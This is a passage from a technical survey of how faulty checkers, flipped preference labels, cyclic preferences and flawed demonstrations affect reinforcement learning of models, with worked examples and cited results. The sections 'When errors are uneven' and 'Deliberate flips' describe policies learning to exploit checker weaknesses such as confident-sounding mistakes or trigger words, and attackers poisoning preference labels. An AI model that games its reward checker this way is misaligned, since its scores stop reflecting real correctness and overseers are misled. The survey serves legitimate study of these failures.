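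The equation fits the speeds of these changes less well. At the starting accuracy, it predicts a decline at J = −0.1 about fifteen times slower than the improvement with a perfect checker, yet the model trained at J = −0.1 lost more accuracy than the one trained with a perfect checker gained. As a partial explanation, Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have written longer answers as it deteriorated, running past the length limit. The software gave those answers no reward, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

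The two runs with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm. Rad and colleagues connect this to the behaviour of the equation late in training, but at that stage the equation gives faster progress when the checker never rejects a right answer, which makes false negatives the more harmful error. False positives are more harmful under the equation early in training, when most answers are wrong. A checker that accepts no wrong programs then gives very few rewards, so each one stands out. At 87% wrong answers, s is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning is more than twice as fast in the first case. This advantage shrinks with groups of only eight answers, because most groups then contain no reward.

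The experiment was too short to show that noise changes only the speed of learning. After 1,410 steps, the noisy runs with positive J were still behind the run with the perfect checker, and Rad and colleagues leave open where they would have ended. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning but also lower the final result when training has a fixed budget and a KL penalty. The size of this drop depends strongly on the model.

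### When errors are uneven

The theory assumes that the checker accepts all right answers to a question at one rate and all wrong answers at another. It also assumes that errors are independent, and it describes the average path of many small updates. The theory allows error rates to change during training, but the equation then gives only the direction of learning at each moment. The experiment kept the rates fixed. The first assumption matters most, because a policy can learn to produce whichever wrong answers the checker tends to accept.

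Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers, 10% of ordinary mistakes and every mistake written in a confident tone. At first, 50% of the answers are right, 45% are ordinary mistakes and 5% are confident mistakes. The average false-positive rate is 19%, so J is 0.90 − 0.19 = 0.71, and training reduces mistakes for a while. But it removes ordinary mistakes faster, so confident ones make up a growing share of the wrong answers. This pushes the false-positive rate towards 100% and J towards −0.1, even though the checker's rules stay the same. Eventually, most answers are confident mistakes.

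*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows a similar effect with checkers that accept wrong answers whenever a specific trigger is present. Some triggers made training level off too low, and one involving the word "python" made it collapse. The researchers then made the triggers work only part of the time. At 80%, the "python" trigger delayed training substantially but no longer caused a full collapse. One model began to collapse, recovered after about step 100 and reached a mediocre level. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the trigger and training was only slightly slower than normal. A likely reason is that a wrong answer that passes half the time earns less reward on average than a right one, while a wrong answer that always passes earns the same reward and may be easier to produce.

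Error rates can also differ between questions. If a checker reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, J is 0.8 on every question and the model should improve on all of them. If 10% of the questions have a wrong answer key instead, the checker is perfect on the other 90%, but on the faulty ones it rejects every right answer and accepts the wrong answer that matches the key. J is negative on those questions, and training reinforces that wrong answer if the model ever produces it.

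A faulty key also affects all the answers in a GRPO group together, so sampling more answers does not average out the error. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that four earlier studies assumed errors were independent, and examines that assumption on 24,998 real groups of eight answers. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the amount of harm depends less on the error rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error, but calls the evidence thin outside a narrow set of settings.

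### Correcting for flipped labels

Training on comparisons has a similar threshold. If each preference label is flipped with probability e, most labels still favour the attempt that raters truly prefer as long as e is below one half, but by a smaller margin. In the plug example, a score gap of 1.5 makes raters prefer attempt A about 82% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, A wins only 69% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them estimates a gap of about 0.8.

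Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this bias by changing the loss. For each pair, the algorithm calculates the ordinary DPO loss twice, once with the label as recorded and once with the label reversed. It then combines them:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(as labelled) − e × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2e).

Subtracting part of the reversed loss cancels the average effect of the flips. To see this, let L be the loss with the true label and L′ the loss with the opposite label. With probability 1 − e the recorded label is true, and the corrected loss is [(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e). With probability e the label is flipped, so L and L′ change places. The average is

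{(1 − e)[(1 − e)L − eL′] + e[(1 − e)L′ − eL]} / (1 − 2e).

The L′ terms cancel, leaving [(1 − e)² − e²]L / (1 − 2e). Since (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, this equals L. The average corrected loss is therefore the same as the loss on clean labels, even though nobody knows which labels are wrong. The same correction works for training a reward model.

The correction makes the signal noisier because the formula multiplies the two losses by large weights of opposite sign, which grow as e approaches one half. The variance column below gives the variance of the corrected loss on a single label, divided by (L − L′)². The last column gives Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate of how much more data the corrected method needs to match the guarantee for clean labels.

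| e | Weight on loss as labelled | Weight subtracted for reversed loss | Relative variance | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 2.8 times |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 25 times |

With a gap of 1.5, for example, the clean loss is 0.20. At e = 0.4, the corrected loss is −2.80 for a true label and 4.70 for a flipped one. Their average, weighted by their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, is 0.20, but the average over a small dataset may be far from that. At e = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the labels contain no information.

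The negative values create another difficulty. Ordinary DPO pushes less and less on a pair once the policy agrees with its label. The corrected loss adds a constant e/(1 − 2e) to the push, which is 0.33 at e = 0.2 and 2 at e = 0.4, so the push never fades to zero. A network flexible enough to memorise individual pairs could keep lowering this loss by widening the gap on every label, including the flipped ones. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof rules this out by limiting the size of the network's parameters. Their guarantee on the final reward covers only log-linear policies, a simpler class in which scores are weighted sums of fixed features.

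Their main experiment used GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from short openings. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 out of 1, while the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. Conservative DPO, a milder alternative that adds part of the loss for the reversed label instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83. With a separately trained reward model, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. The flips were random and the researchers knew their rate, as the theory assumes, so this was an easier test than labels that favour genuinely wrong answers.

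### Unknown error rates

With real labels, e is unknown, and it may not be possible to estimate it from the preference data alone. If A wins 69% of comparisons, the true gap may be 0.8 with no flips, or 1.5 with 20% flips. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their proof but tune it by trial in practice. They tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers and got the best results with 0.1, though this does not establish that 10% of the labels are wrong.

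A poor guess has predictable effects. If the assumed rate is e′ and the true rate is e, the average corrected loss becomes

[(1 − e − e′)L + (e − e′)L′] / (1 − 2e′).

Assuming that 20% of labels are flipped when 40% are gives a loss of 0.67L + 0.33L′, the same as uncorrected training with one-third of the labels flipped, so the low guess still helps. Assuming 40% when the true rate is 20% gives 2L − L′. The negative weight on L′ rewards the policy for continually widening the gap, which makes it overconfident.

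The formula also shows that the correction can make training worse when errors cluster. Suppose 40% of labels are wrong overall, but only because raters always choose wrongly on one kind of pair. With the correction set to 40%, the average loss on that kind of pair is 3L′ − 2L, whereas uncorrected training would give L′. Both losses train the wrong preference on those pairs, but the corrected loss does so more strongly.

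### Errors that depend on the example

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace the single rate with a separate flip probability for each pair. A small model estimates it from the length of the two answers, how improbable their wording is to the language model, and the size of the score gap between them. Long or difficult answers, for instance, may cause more labelling errors. If p is the policy's estimate of the probability that the recorded label is the true preference, and ε is the estimated flip probability, the loss is

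−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

This loss reduces the influence of suspicious labels. If p = 0.18 and ε = 0.2, the label's weight in the gradient is 0.29, compared with 0.82 in ordinary DPO. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no influence, and above that the policy learns the opposite of the recorded label. After a warm-up period for the flip model, the algorithm alternates between training it and training the language model.

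Xu and colleagues prove that the method has the same ideal solution as training on clean labels if the flip probabilities are correct. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly if the policy already predicts the clean preferences correctly. Because each proof assumes that one of the two models is already correct, the results do not guarantee that both will become correct when trained together from a poor start.

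In their experiments, flips depended on features of each pair instead of occurring at random. On the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% flips, a small model trained with ordinary DPO identified the better answer in 51.9% of clean test pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues' uniform correction lowered this to 47.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the example-dependent method reached 70.8%. With 20% flips, the uniform correction instead raised accuracy from 58.6% to 61.7%. The test favours the example-dependent method because the researchers generated the flips with the same type of formula as its flip model, although they gave that model only the length features.

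A policy can also score well on test pairs while writing much worse answers. On another dataset, HH_Golden, ordinary DPO was still 93.5% accurate after 10% of the labels were flipped. But its written answers beat those of the starting policy only 34% of the time, as judged by a language model, down from 87% without added flips. An error rate far below one half was therefore enough to leave the policy worse than it started. On UltraFeedback, the same small model trained with ordinary DPO still beat its starting policy at every flip rate tested. But Mistral-7B, a larger model, had a win rate against its starting policy of 46% with 20% flips and 35% with 40%. The damage from systematic flips thus depends heavily on both the data and the model.

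### Deliberate flips

An attacker would choose the most damaging labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that, in a log-linear policy, flipping a pair's label changes the pair's contribution to training by a fixed amount. That amount depends on how much the features of the two answers differ, so the defender can calculate it without knowing which label is true. If at most K labels have been flipped, the method removes the K pairs whose flips would change training the most before training begins. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

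They prove a limit on how far training can drift from DPO on the full clean dataset, whichever K labels the attacker flips. The limit has two parts, the influence of flips among the remaining pairs and the loss of clean information from the removed ones. The proof requires a log-linear policy, training that stays within a bounded region, and a K no smaller than the real number of flips. Setting K too high discards more good data.

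The guarantee does not show that removing pairs is better than doing nothing, and Yang and colleagues note that their theorem does not rank the methods. In ordinary DPO, the attacker can shift the average training signal by at most the sum of the K largest impacts divided by the number of pairs. The general formula for Yang and colleagues' method already includes this amount as a possible loss of clean information, then adds the effect of the flips that were not removed. The method helps if the removed pairs carry much the same information as the remaining ones, so that little is lost.

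### Several raters with persistent biases

Hiring more raters reduces random error, but it may not reduce bias. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how much of each remains. In each round, a learner makes one attempt, and M sources compare it with one by a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the new attempt may differ from an ideal judge's, by a total of at most ω over K rounds.

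They measure performance by regret, which is the best policy's probability of beating the reference policy minus the learner's, summed over all rounds. If the learner already knows how its environment responds to actions, their algorithm keeps total regret to the order of √(K/M) + ω. They also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Adding more sources shrinks the √(K/M) term, which comes from random error, but not the ω term, which comes from persistent mismatch.

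With 10,000 rounds, 25 sources and ω = 50 (an average mismatch of half a percentage point), regret is about 20 + 50 = 70, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With 100 sources it is about 10 + 50 = 60, so four times as many labels reduce regret only slightly. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can be much worse, with regret of the order of ω√K, or 5,000 here. A biased estimate can make a poor policy look good for many rounds, because the learner's margin of uncertainty allows only for random error. Shi and colleagues' algorithm limits this by giving less weight to rounds where its estimate is uncertain.

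Their proof that some loss is unavoidable considers two actions, one slightly better than the other, and sources that all respond as if tossing a coin. Even with a thousand such sources, the learner cannot discover which action is better. If the mismatch has the same average size in every round, ω grows in proportion to K, and no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per round will shrink. Raters who share a misleading camera angle may have this kind of mismatch.

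If the learner must also discover how its environment works, the total includes another term, which does not depend on M because all the sources judge the same attempt. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on ω, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true mismatch exceeds that limit. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default. In the example above this is 20, which allows an average mismatch of only 0.2 percentage points per round.

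## Why training on inconsistent feedback can oscillate

Inconsistent feedback can pull a policy one way and then the other, so that it neither improves nor deteriorates steadily. Whether the policy settles depends on the size of its updates and on whether its behaviour changes the feedback it gets next.

### Alternating targets

An invented example shows the simplest case. A learner adjusts a single number, x, and each piece of feedback sets a target for it. The targets alternate between +1 and −1, and each time the learner moves a fraction s of the way from its current position to the target. After a few steps, x swings between two points, −h and h. A move from −h towards +1 ends at −h + s(1 + h), and setting this equal to h gives

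h = s / (2 − s).

With s = 0.5 the swing is ±0.33, and with s = 0.1 it is ±0.05. But smaller steps also make the learner follow good feedback more slowly. If the target stayed at +1, a learner starting from 0 would cover 90% of the distance in 4 steps with s = 0.5 and in 22 steps with s = 0.1.

If a coin toss decides each target, x can move further from 0 than it does under strict alternation, because several +1s can come in a row. Its typical distance from 0 (root mean square) is then 0.58 for s = 0.5 and 0.23 for s = 0.1.

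Averaging removes the regular swing, since the mean of any two successive positions is 0. Real training averages many labels in each update, so contradictory labels in a fixed dataset tend to produce a stable compromise. The targets in this example alternate regardless of what the learner does, but oscillation is harder to remove when the learner's behaviour determines which feedback comes next.

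### Preferences without a winner

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of loop for language models in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. Their main example has three possible answers to one question, with cyclic preferences as in rock-paper-scissors. Each entry below is the probability that raters prefer the row's answer to the column's, and the margin a is between 0 and 0.5.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
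|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 + a | 0.5 − a |
| B | 0.5 − a | 0.5 | 0.5 + a |
| C | 0.5 + a | 0.5 − a | 0.5 |

Such a cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The margin for each pair is 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) pools preferences in this way, defining a preference probability as the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers one answer to the other.

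Chen, He and colleagues mainly studied identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses win rates directly and does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. In each round, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

reference probability × exp(β × win rate),

where the win rate is the answer's chance of beating an answer drawn from a comparison pool. Three settings control the loop:

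- α, from 0 to 1, is how far the reference policy follows the current policy. At 0 the reference never changes, and at 1 it is always the current policy.
- β is the strength of the update. It is the inverse of the KL penalty weight, also written β, in the standard procedure, so here a larger β means a weaker penalty.
- λ, from 0 to 1, is the share of the comparison pool that comes from the current policy. The rest comes from a fixed source.

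The table below applies this rule with a = 0.3, α = 0.5, β = 10 and λ = 1. The fixed part of the reference gives the answers equal probability, and the first policy favours A.

| Round | A | B | C | Wins against previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | – |
| 2 | 32% | 6% | 62% | 57% |
| 3 | 4% | 24% | 72% | 57% |
| 4 | 1% | 88% | 11% | 67% |
| 5 | 45% | 54% | 1% | 62% |
| 6 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 64% |

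When most answers in the pool are A, C takes over because it beats A. B then beats C and replaces it, and A beats B and replaces it in turn. This cycle produces no overall progress. Each answer beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin, so every policy in the table wins exactly 50% of comparisons against an even mix of A, B and C. A company that tested each new model only against the last would still see constant progress, because every version clearly beats the one before it.

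### When the swings grow

Chen, He and colleagues prove that the even split is unstable in this example if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

The two terms come from two effects on a small imbalance between the answers. A share α of the imbalance carries over to the next round, and the comparisons add a new imbalance βλa/√3 times the size of the old one. The new imbalance is at right angles to the old one because a surplus of A raises C and lowers B without directly changing A. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared size of the imbalance is therefore multiplied by α² + (βλa)²/3 each round. If this factor exceeds 1, the imbalance grows and the policy circles the even split without settling.

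With a = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the first term is 0.25, so instability begins when the second exceeds 0.75. The second term reaches 0.75 at βλ = 5, for instance with β = 5 and only fresh samples, or with β = 10 and half of the samples fresh. The run in the table has βλ = 10, which makes the sum of the two terms 3.25, so a small imbalance grows about 1.8-fold per round until the fixed part of the reference limits it.

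A separate condition guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point, for any set of preferences:

α + (βλ/2) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1.

Here P is the table of preference probabilities, and ‖P − ½‖ is the largest factor by which the table can stretch a vector after we subtract 0.5 from every entry. For the three-answer cycle, this is √3 × a, or about 0.52 when a = 0.3. The thresholds for that margin are as follows.

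| α | Convergence guaranteed below βλ = | Unstable above βλ = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 5.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.52 |
| 1 | No guarantee | 0 |

With α = 0.5, values of βλ between 1.92 and 5 fall between the two conditions. A policy that starts near the even split spirals back to it, because small imbalances shrink each round. Neither condition determines what happens to a policy that starts far away. With α = 1, even the weakest update is unstable, because all the old imbalance carries over and the comparisons always add to it.

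An update strength of 10 corresponds to a KL penalty weight of 0.1, which is not extreme. But the formulas assume that each round reaches its exact optimum, that the preference probabilities are known, and that the policy can set the probability of each answer freely. A real fine-tuning round that stops early moves the policy less. The researchers also analysed DPO under similar assumptions and found the same kinds of failure.

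### Cycles built from human scores

To test their predictions on human data, Chen, He and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 chatbot answers with human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They formed 7,497 sets, each with four answers to one prompt. For each pair of answers in a set, they picked one of the five attributes at random and used the sigmoid function to turn the difference between the two answers' scores on it into a preference probability. An answer scoring one point higher is therefore preferred 73% of the time, and one scoring two points higher is preferred 88% of the time.

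This produced cycles in 118 sets. Another 4,924 were strongly transitive, meaning the answers can be ranked so that raters prefer the first to the third at least as strongly as they prefer the first to the second or the second to the third. The researchers excluded the remaining 2,455 sets. They then simulated 3,000 rounds of the update rule on each set they kept, without training a language model.

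On the cyclic sets, policies converged when α and βλ were small, and the average swing grew as either increased. Some sets barely oscillated at settings that produced large swings in others. The same patterns appeared when the researchers estimated each preference from only five simulated comparisons. The timing of the strongest oscillations differed so much between repeated runs that averaging hid them, so the researchers showed individual runs.

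The experiment supports the theory's account of what happens once a cycle exists. Scores on any single attribute always give a ranking, so the cycles came from switching attributes at random between pairs. Real raters may also switch attributes between pairs, but 118 out of 7,497 is not an estimate of how often they produce cycles. Some real training runs with language models and robots are also unstable, though cyclic preferences are only one possible cause.

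### Consistent preferences can remove variety

When preferences don't form a cycle, the same loop can fail by converging on one answer instead of oscillating. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. With β = 5, each round multiplies the odds of A by about 1.65. If the reference always follows the current policy, A's share rises from 50% to 99% in ten rounds and keeps approaching 100%, so the 40% who prefer B hardly ever get it. With α = 0.9, A's share levels off at about 99%, and with α = 0.5 at about 73%.

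Chen, He and colleagues prove that with α = 1 and strongly transitive preferences, the policy eventually gives only the top-ranked answer, apart from some special cases with ties. A smaller α prevents complete collapse, but strong updates can still bring the policy very close. In the HelpSteer simulations, raising α or βλ reduced the variety of the final policy almost to zero on the strongly transitive sets. When the researchers varied β and λ separately, a larger share of fresh samples left slightly more variety. Mixing in older samples can therefore reduce oscillation without preserving variety, whereas a fixed reference and weaker updates help with both.

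### Trainers judge against current skill

Feedback can also change because people judge a learner relative to what it can already do. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog. Online workers had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, they set a slider between −50 and +50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

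The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, one group of workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, another saw an alright dog that took a detour around them, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the last round, all three groups saw the dog take the detour, but they rated its first step very differently.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
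|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Individual ratings also varied widely. Still, the same step in the same place earned praise from one group and punishment from another. Both responses make sense because the detour is progress for a dog that used to walk through the green squares, but not for one that had already behaved better. If a learner improves during training, its trainer's ratings may change in the same way, and a learner that stores them as fixed rewards will then have contradictory data.

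MacGlashan and colleagues propose interpreting the feedback as an advantage, the value of an action minus the average value of the actions the policy currently takes. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the direct route 10. For a dog that nearly always goes through the green squares, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 2 = +4. Once the dog nearly always takes the detour, that advantage falls to about 0, which matches how trainers stop praising a behaviour that has become routine. For a dog that has learned the direct route, the detour's advantage is 6 − 10 = −4.

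Their algorithm, COACH, applies this idea by making an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the rating. It does not try to learn a permanent score for the action. They prove that the method reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the feedback equals the advantage on average. This condition is demanding because the trainer must work out what the learner usually does by watching it.

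TAMER, an earlier method than COACH, learns to predict the trainer's ratings and picks the action with the highest prediction. In an experiment comparing the two, a trainer used many quick rewards to teach a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the TAMER robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once more for staying still, and it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted rating for staying still below the one for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

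This could lead to oscillation if the trainer praises the right behaviour strongly after each lapse and less once it returns. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated a single reversal, not sustained oscillation. Their trainer was one of the researchers and used teaching strategies that suit COACH.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH algorithm can behave suboptimally whether people give feedback as rewards, as statements about the right policy or as advantages. They prove that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under all three.

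Storing feedback for reuse is harder when its meaning depends on the learner's skill. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to neural networks and trained agents in Minecraft with 10–15 minutes of human feedback. The system replays old feedback and weights each action by its current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. An action that has gone from 30% to 90% counts three times as much. This corrects for changes in how often the agent takes an action but does not update the trainer's judgment, so praise for an early detour remains praise after the agent has learned a better route.

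### Anchors, smaller updates and older data

The stability formula suggests several ways to stop a cycle, such as anchoring the policy more firmly to a fixed reference. With a = 0.3 and βλ = 4, for example, the even split is unstable at α = 0.9 but stable at α = 0.5.

Another way to reduce oscillation is to make each update smaller. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, do this for image generators. They warn that training can become unstable if each new policy is the best response to the last one. Their update includes two penalties. The first, with weight η, penalises moving away from the previous policy, which keeps training stable. The second, with weight τ, penalises moving away from a fixed reference, which discourages over-optimisation.

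Their ideal update has the same form as the IPO rule, with α = 1 − τ/η, β = 1/η and λ = 1. For the cycle with a = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the best response alone corresponds to α = 0 and β = 10, and a small imbalance grows 1.7-fold per round. Adding the second penalty with η = 1 gives α = 0.9 and β = 1, so the imbalance shrinks by about 8% per round. Both versions have the same resting point, but only the second reaches it. Following the current policy closely is therefore safe if the updates are weak enough and some of the fixed anchor remains.

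A third remedy is to mix in older data, which lowers λ. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B for three rounds on comparisons between its own answers and GPT-4o's, with GPT-4o as the rater. Each round reused up to 30% of the pairs from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before that. The final model's win rate against GPT-4o, corrected for answer length, was 44.9% with the older pairs and 35.0% without them.

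The researchers suggest that a model trained without the older pairs may return to habits that earlier rounds had penalised, but they could not confirm this because they measured only overall scores. Each figure also comes from a single run, and GPT-4o both rated the training answers and judged the test.

### Looking for an equilibrium

These remedies stabilize the updates, but they do not determine which policy is best when no ranking exists. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors proposed in 2023, aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the three-answer cycle, this is the even split. Always answering A is not an equilibrium because, when a = 0.3, it loses 80% of the time to a policy that always answers C.

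If one answer beats every other answer, even by 51% to 49%, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time, so an equilibrium does not always produce varied answers.

Finding the equilibrium can itself involve oscillation. Many of these methods rely on repeated updates like the IPO rule with α = 1, and the successive policies can circle the equilibrium while their average approaches it. To use the average, a company would have to keep every version of the model and choose one at random for each question. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) notes that averaging can be cumbersome for neural networks. A convergence proof is therefore more useful if it covers the final policy and not only the average.

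| Method | Policy that the proof covers |
|---|---|
| Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) | Average |
| Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) | Average |
| Dynamic self-play preference optimisation (DSPPO) | Average |
| Nash-MD | Final, with a penalty that shifts the equilibrium |
| Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) | Final |
| Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) | Final |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) | Final, if some equilibrium uses every answer |

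Tsai and colleagues used a practical version of DNO that replaces exact preference probabilities with ratings and keeps only the final model, so the proof does not apply to it. In their main experiment, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o still rose from 31.7% for the starting policy to 45.3% after three rounds. But three rounds may be too few to reveal a slow cycle, and the researchers did not test cyclic preferences.

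*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits each preference into a part that fits a ranking and a part that is purely cyclic. Its method, DSPPO, learns the ranking first. In round t, it weights the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part has zero weight in round 1 and half its normal weight in round 4. On one chatbot benchmark, this schedule raised the win rate by 1.75 percentage points over constant weights, to 44.75%. With a different preference model, constant weights did slightly better on another benchmark after two rounds. The proof covers only the average policy, so the schedule does not guarantee that the final policy stops oscillating.

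According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), existing methods either guarantee convergence only for the average policy or make the final policy converge by penalising distance from the current one. A permanent penalty on distance from a fixed reference policy can also stop the oscillation, but training then settles away from the true equilibrium.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, avoid this bias with OMWU. In each round, the algorithm makes a provisional update based on the latest preferences, checks how answers would fare against the provisional policy, and then makes the real update from the original policy. This counteracts the rotation because the real update accounts for where the policy is heading. On a three-answer cycle, the policy still oscillated at first, then converged at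 a nearly constant rate.

The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every answer a nonzero probability. This is a serious restriction for chatbots, since most possible answers to a question are bad and no equilibrium would include them. The experiments used artificial preference tables with 10 or 100 answers, and the researchers lacked the computing resources to test a language model.

Guaranteeing a good final policy can also require much more data than guaranteeing a good average policy. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* reports that when a learner observes only its own action and the outcome, the best achievable error after t rounds shrinks as t^(−1/2) for the average policy but only as t^(−1/4) for the final one, if the guarantee must hold with high probability. After 10,000 rounds these are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. It also gives an algorithm that achieves the t^(−1/2)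 rate for the final policy when the learner observes the opponent's action too. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) extends this result to the best possible dependence on the number of actions, apart from logarithmic factors. Preference learning meets the condition of observing both actions, because both answers in a comparison are recorded. But these results are for games with a fixed list of actions, and a chatbot can write far too many answers to list.

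## Experiments with flawed demonstrations

A demonstration gives the learner an action to copy at every step, whereas a preference label only ranks two attempts. The policy can therefore learn mistakes directly from demonstrations, and it can retain them if later training keeps pulling it back towards those demonstrations.

### Copying and averaging

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If the policy chooses among a few separate actions, it fits best when it takes each one as often as the demonstrators did. If operators push the plug against the rim in 10% of the recordings from some position, the cloned policy does the same about 10% of the time. An engineer can remove this error by having the policy always take its most probable action, but only if the mistake is in the minority. If it appears in 60% of the recordings, the policy makes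 it every time.

Steering and other continuous actions create a different problem, because the policy often outputs a single number, or a bell curve centred on one. Suppose a wheeled robot is heading for a box. Half the demonstrators steer left, recorded as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. A common loss is the squared difference between the output m and the recorded action, which averages

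½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1.

This is lowest at m = 0, so the robot drives straight into the box, which no demonstrator did. More demonstrations of the same kind don't change the result. If 60% of people steer right, the output moves only to 0.2. A bell curve fitted to the even split has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the robot must steer by at least 0.5 to miss the box, it still hits the box 38% of the time when it samples its steering from this curve.

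The error comes from combining the demonstrations, even though none of these demonstrators made a mistake. A policy that can give left and right separate probabilities avoids it. *LOPAL* (Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee, 2026) shows the same effect with recordings of people playing a driving game. The averaged route left the track at a point where one of the recorded drives stayed on it.

### Imitation combined with reward

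A reward can reveal which recorded actions were bad, but many algorithms keep an imitation term alongside it. The best-known example comes from Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Q-Learning from Demonstrations*. Their algorithm, DQfD, estimates a value Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after action a in state s, and normally takes the action with the highest value. Demonstrations cover only a few actions, so the values of the others could be anything. To keep those values down, DQfD adds a large-margin loss:

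max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E).

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and l is 0 for that action and a positive margin for every other action. The loss does not include the reward, and it reaches zero only when the demonstrated action's value exceeds every other action's value by at least the margin.

Suppose the demonstrator brings the plug to the socket by a slow approach worth 0.5, while a direct approach is worth 0.7. With a margin of 1 and correct values, the loss is 0.7 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.2, so training raises the value of the slow approach and lowers that of the direct one. The reward pulls the other way. If the reward part of training penalises squared errors in the two values, and the imitation loss has weight λ, the total is

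(Q_direct − 0.7)² + (Q_slow − 0.5)² + λ(Q_direct + 1 − Q_slow).

The minimum is at Q_direct = 0.7 − λ/2 and Q_slow = 0.5 + λ/2. With λ = 1 these are 0.2 and 1.0, so the robot keeps using the slow approach. It switches to the direct one only if λ is below 0.2, the true difference in value between the two approaches. More experience can also make it switch, because it gives the reward errors more weight. With λ still at 1, ten times as much weight moves the values to 0.65 and 0.55. But a robot that nearly always takes the slow approach gathers little experience of the direct one.

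DQfD keeps the demonstrations in its replay buffer and applies the imitation loss to them throughout training. Hester and colleagues tested it on 42 Atari games, with three to twelve recorded plays of each. In 41 games, it scored higher over the first million steps than a similar algorithm without demonstrations. It eventually beat the best demonstration in 14 games, whereas imitation alone fell short of the demonstrator in all 42. A learner trained with the imitation loss can therefore surpass its demonstrator, although the loss can also hinder learning.

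In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) built a small grid world with two routes to a goal and supplied demonstrations of only the longer one. DQfD learned the longer route and kept taking it even after it could explore and collect rewards. Their algorithm, the normalised actor-critic (NAC), also started with the longer route but then found the shorter one.

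### Corrupted driving data

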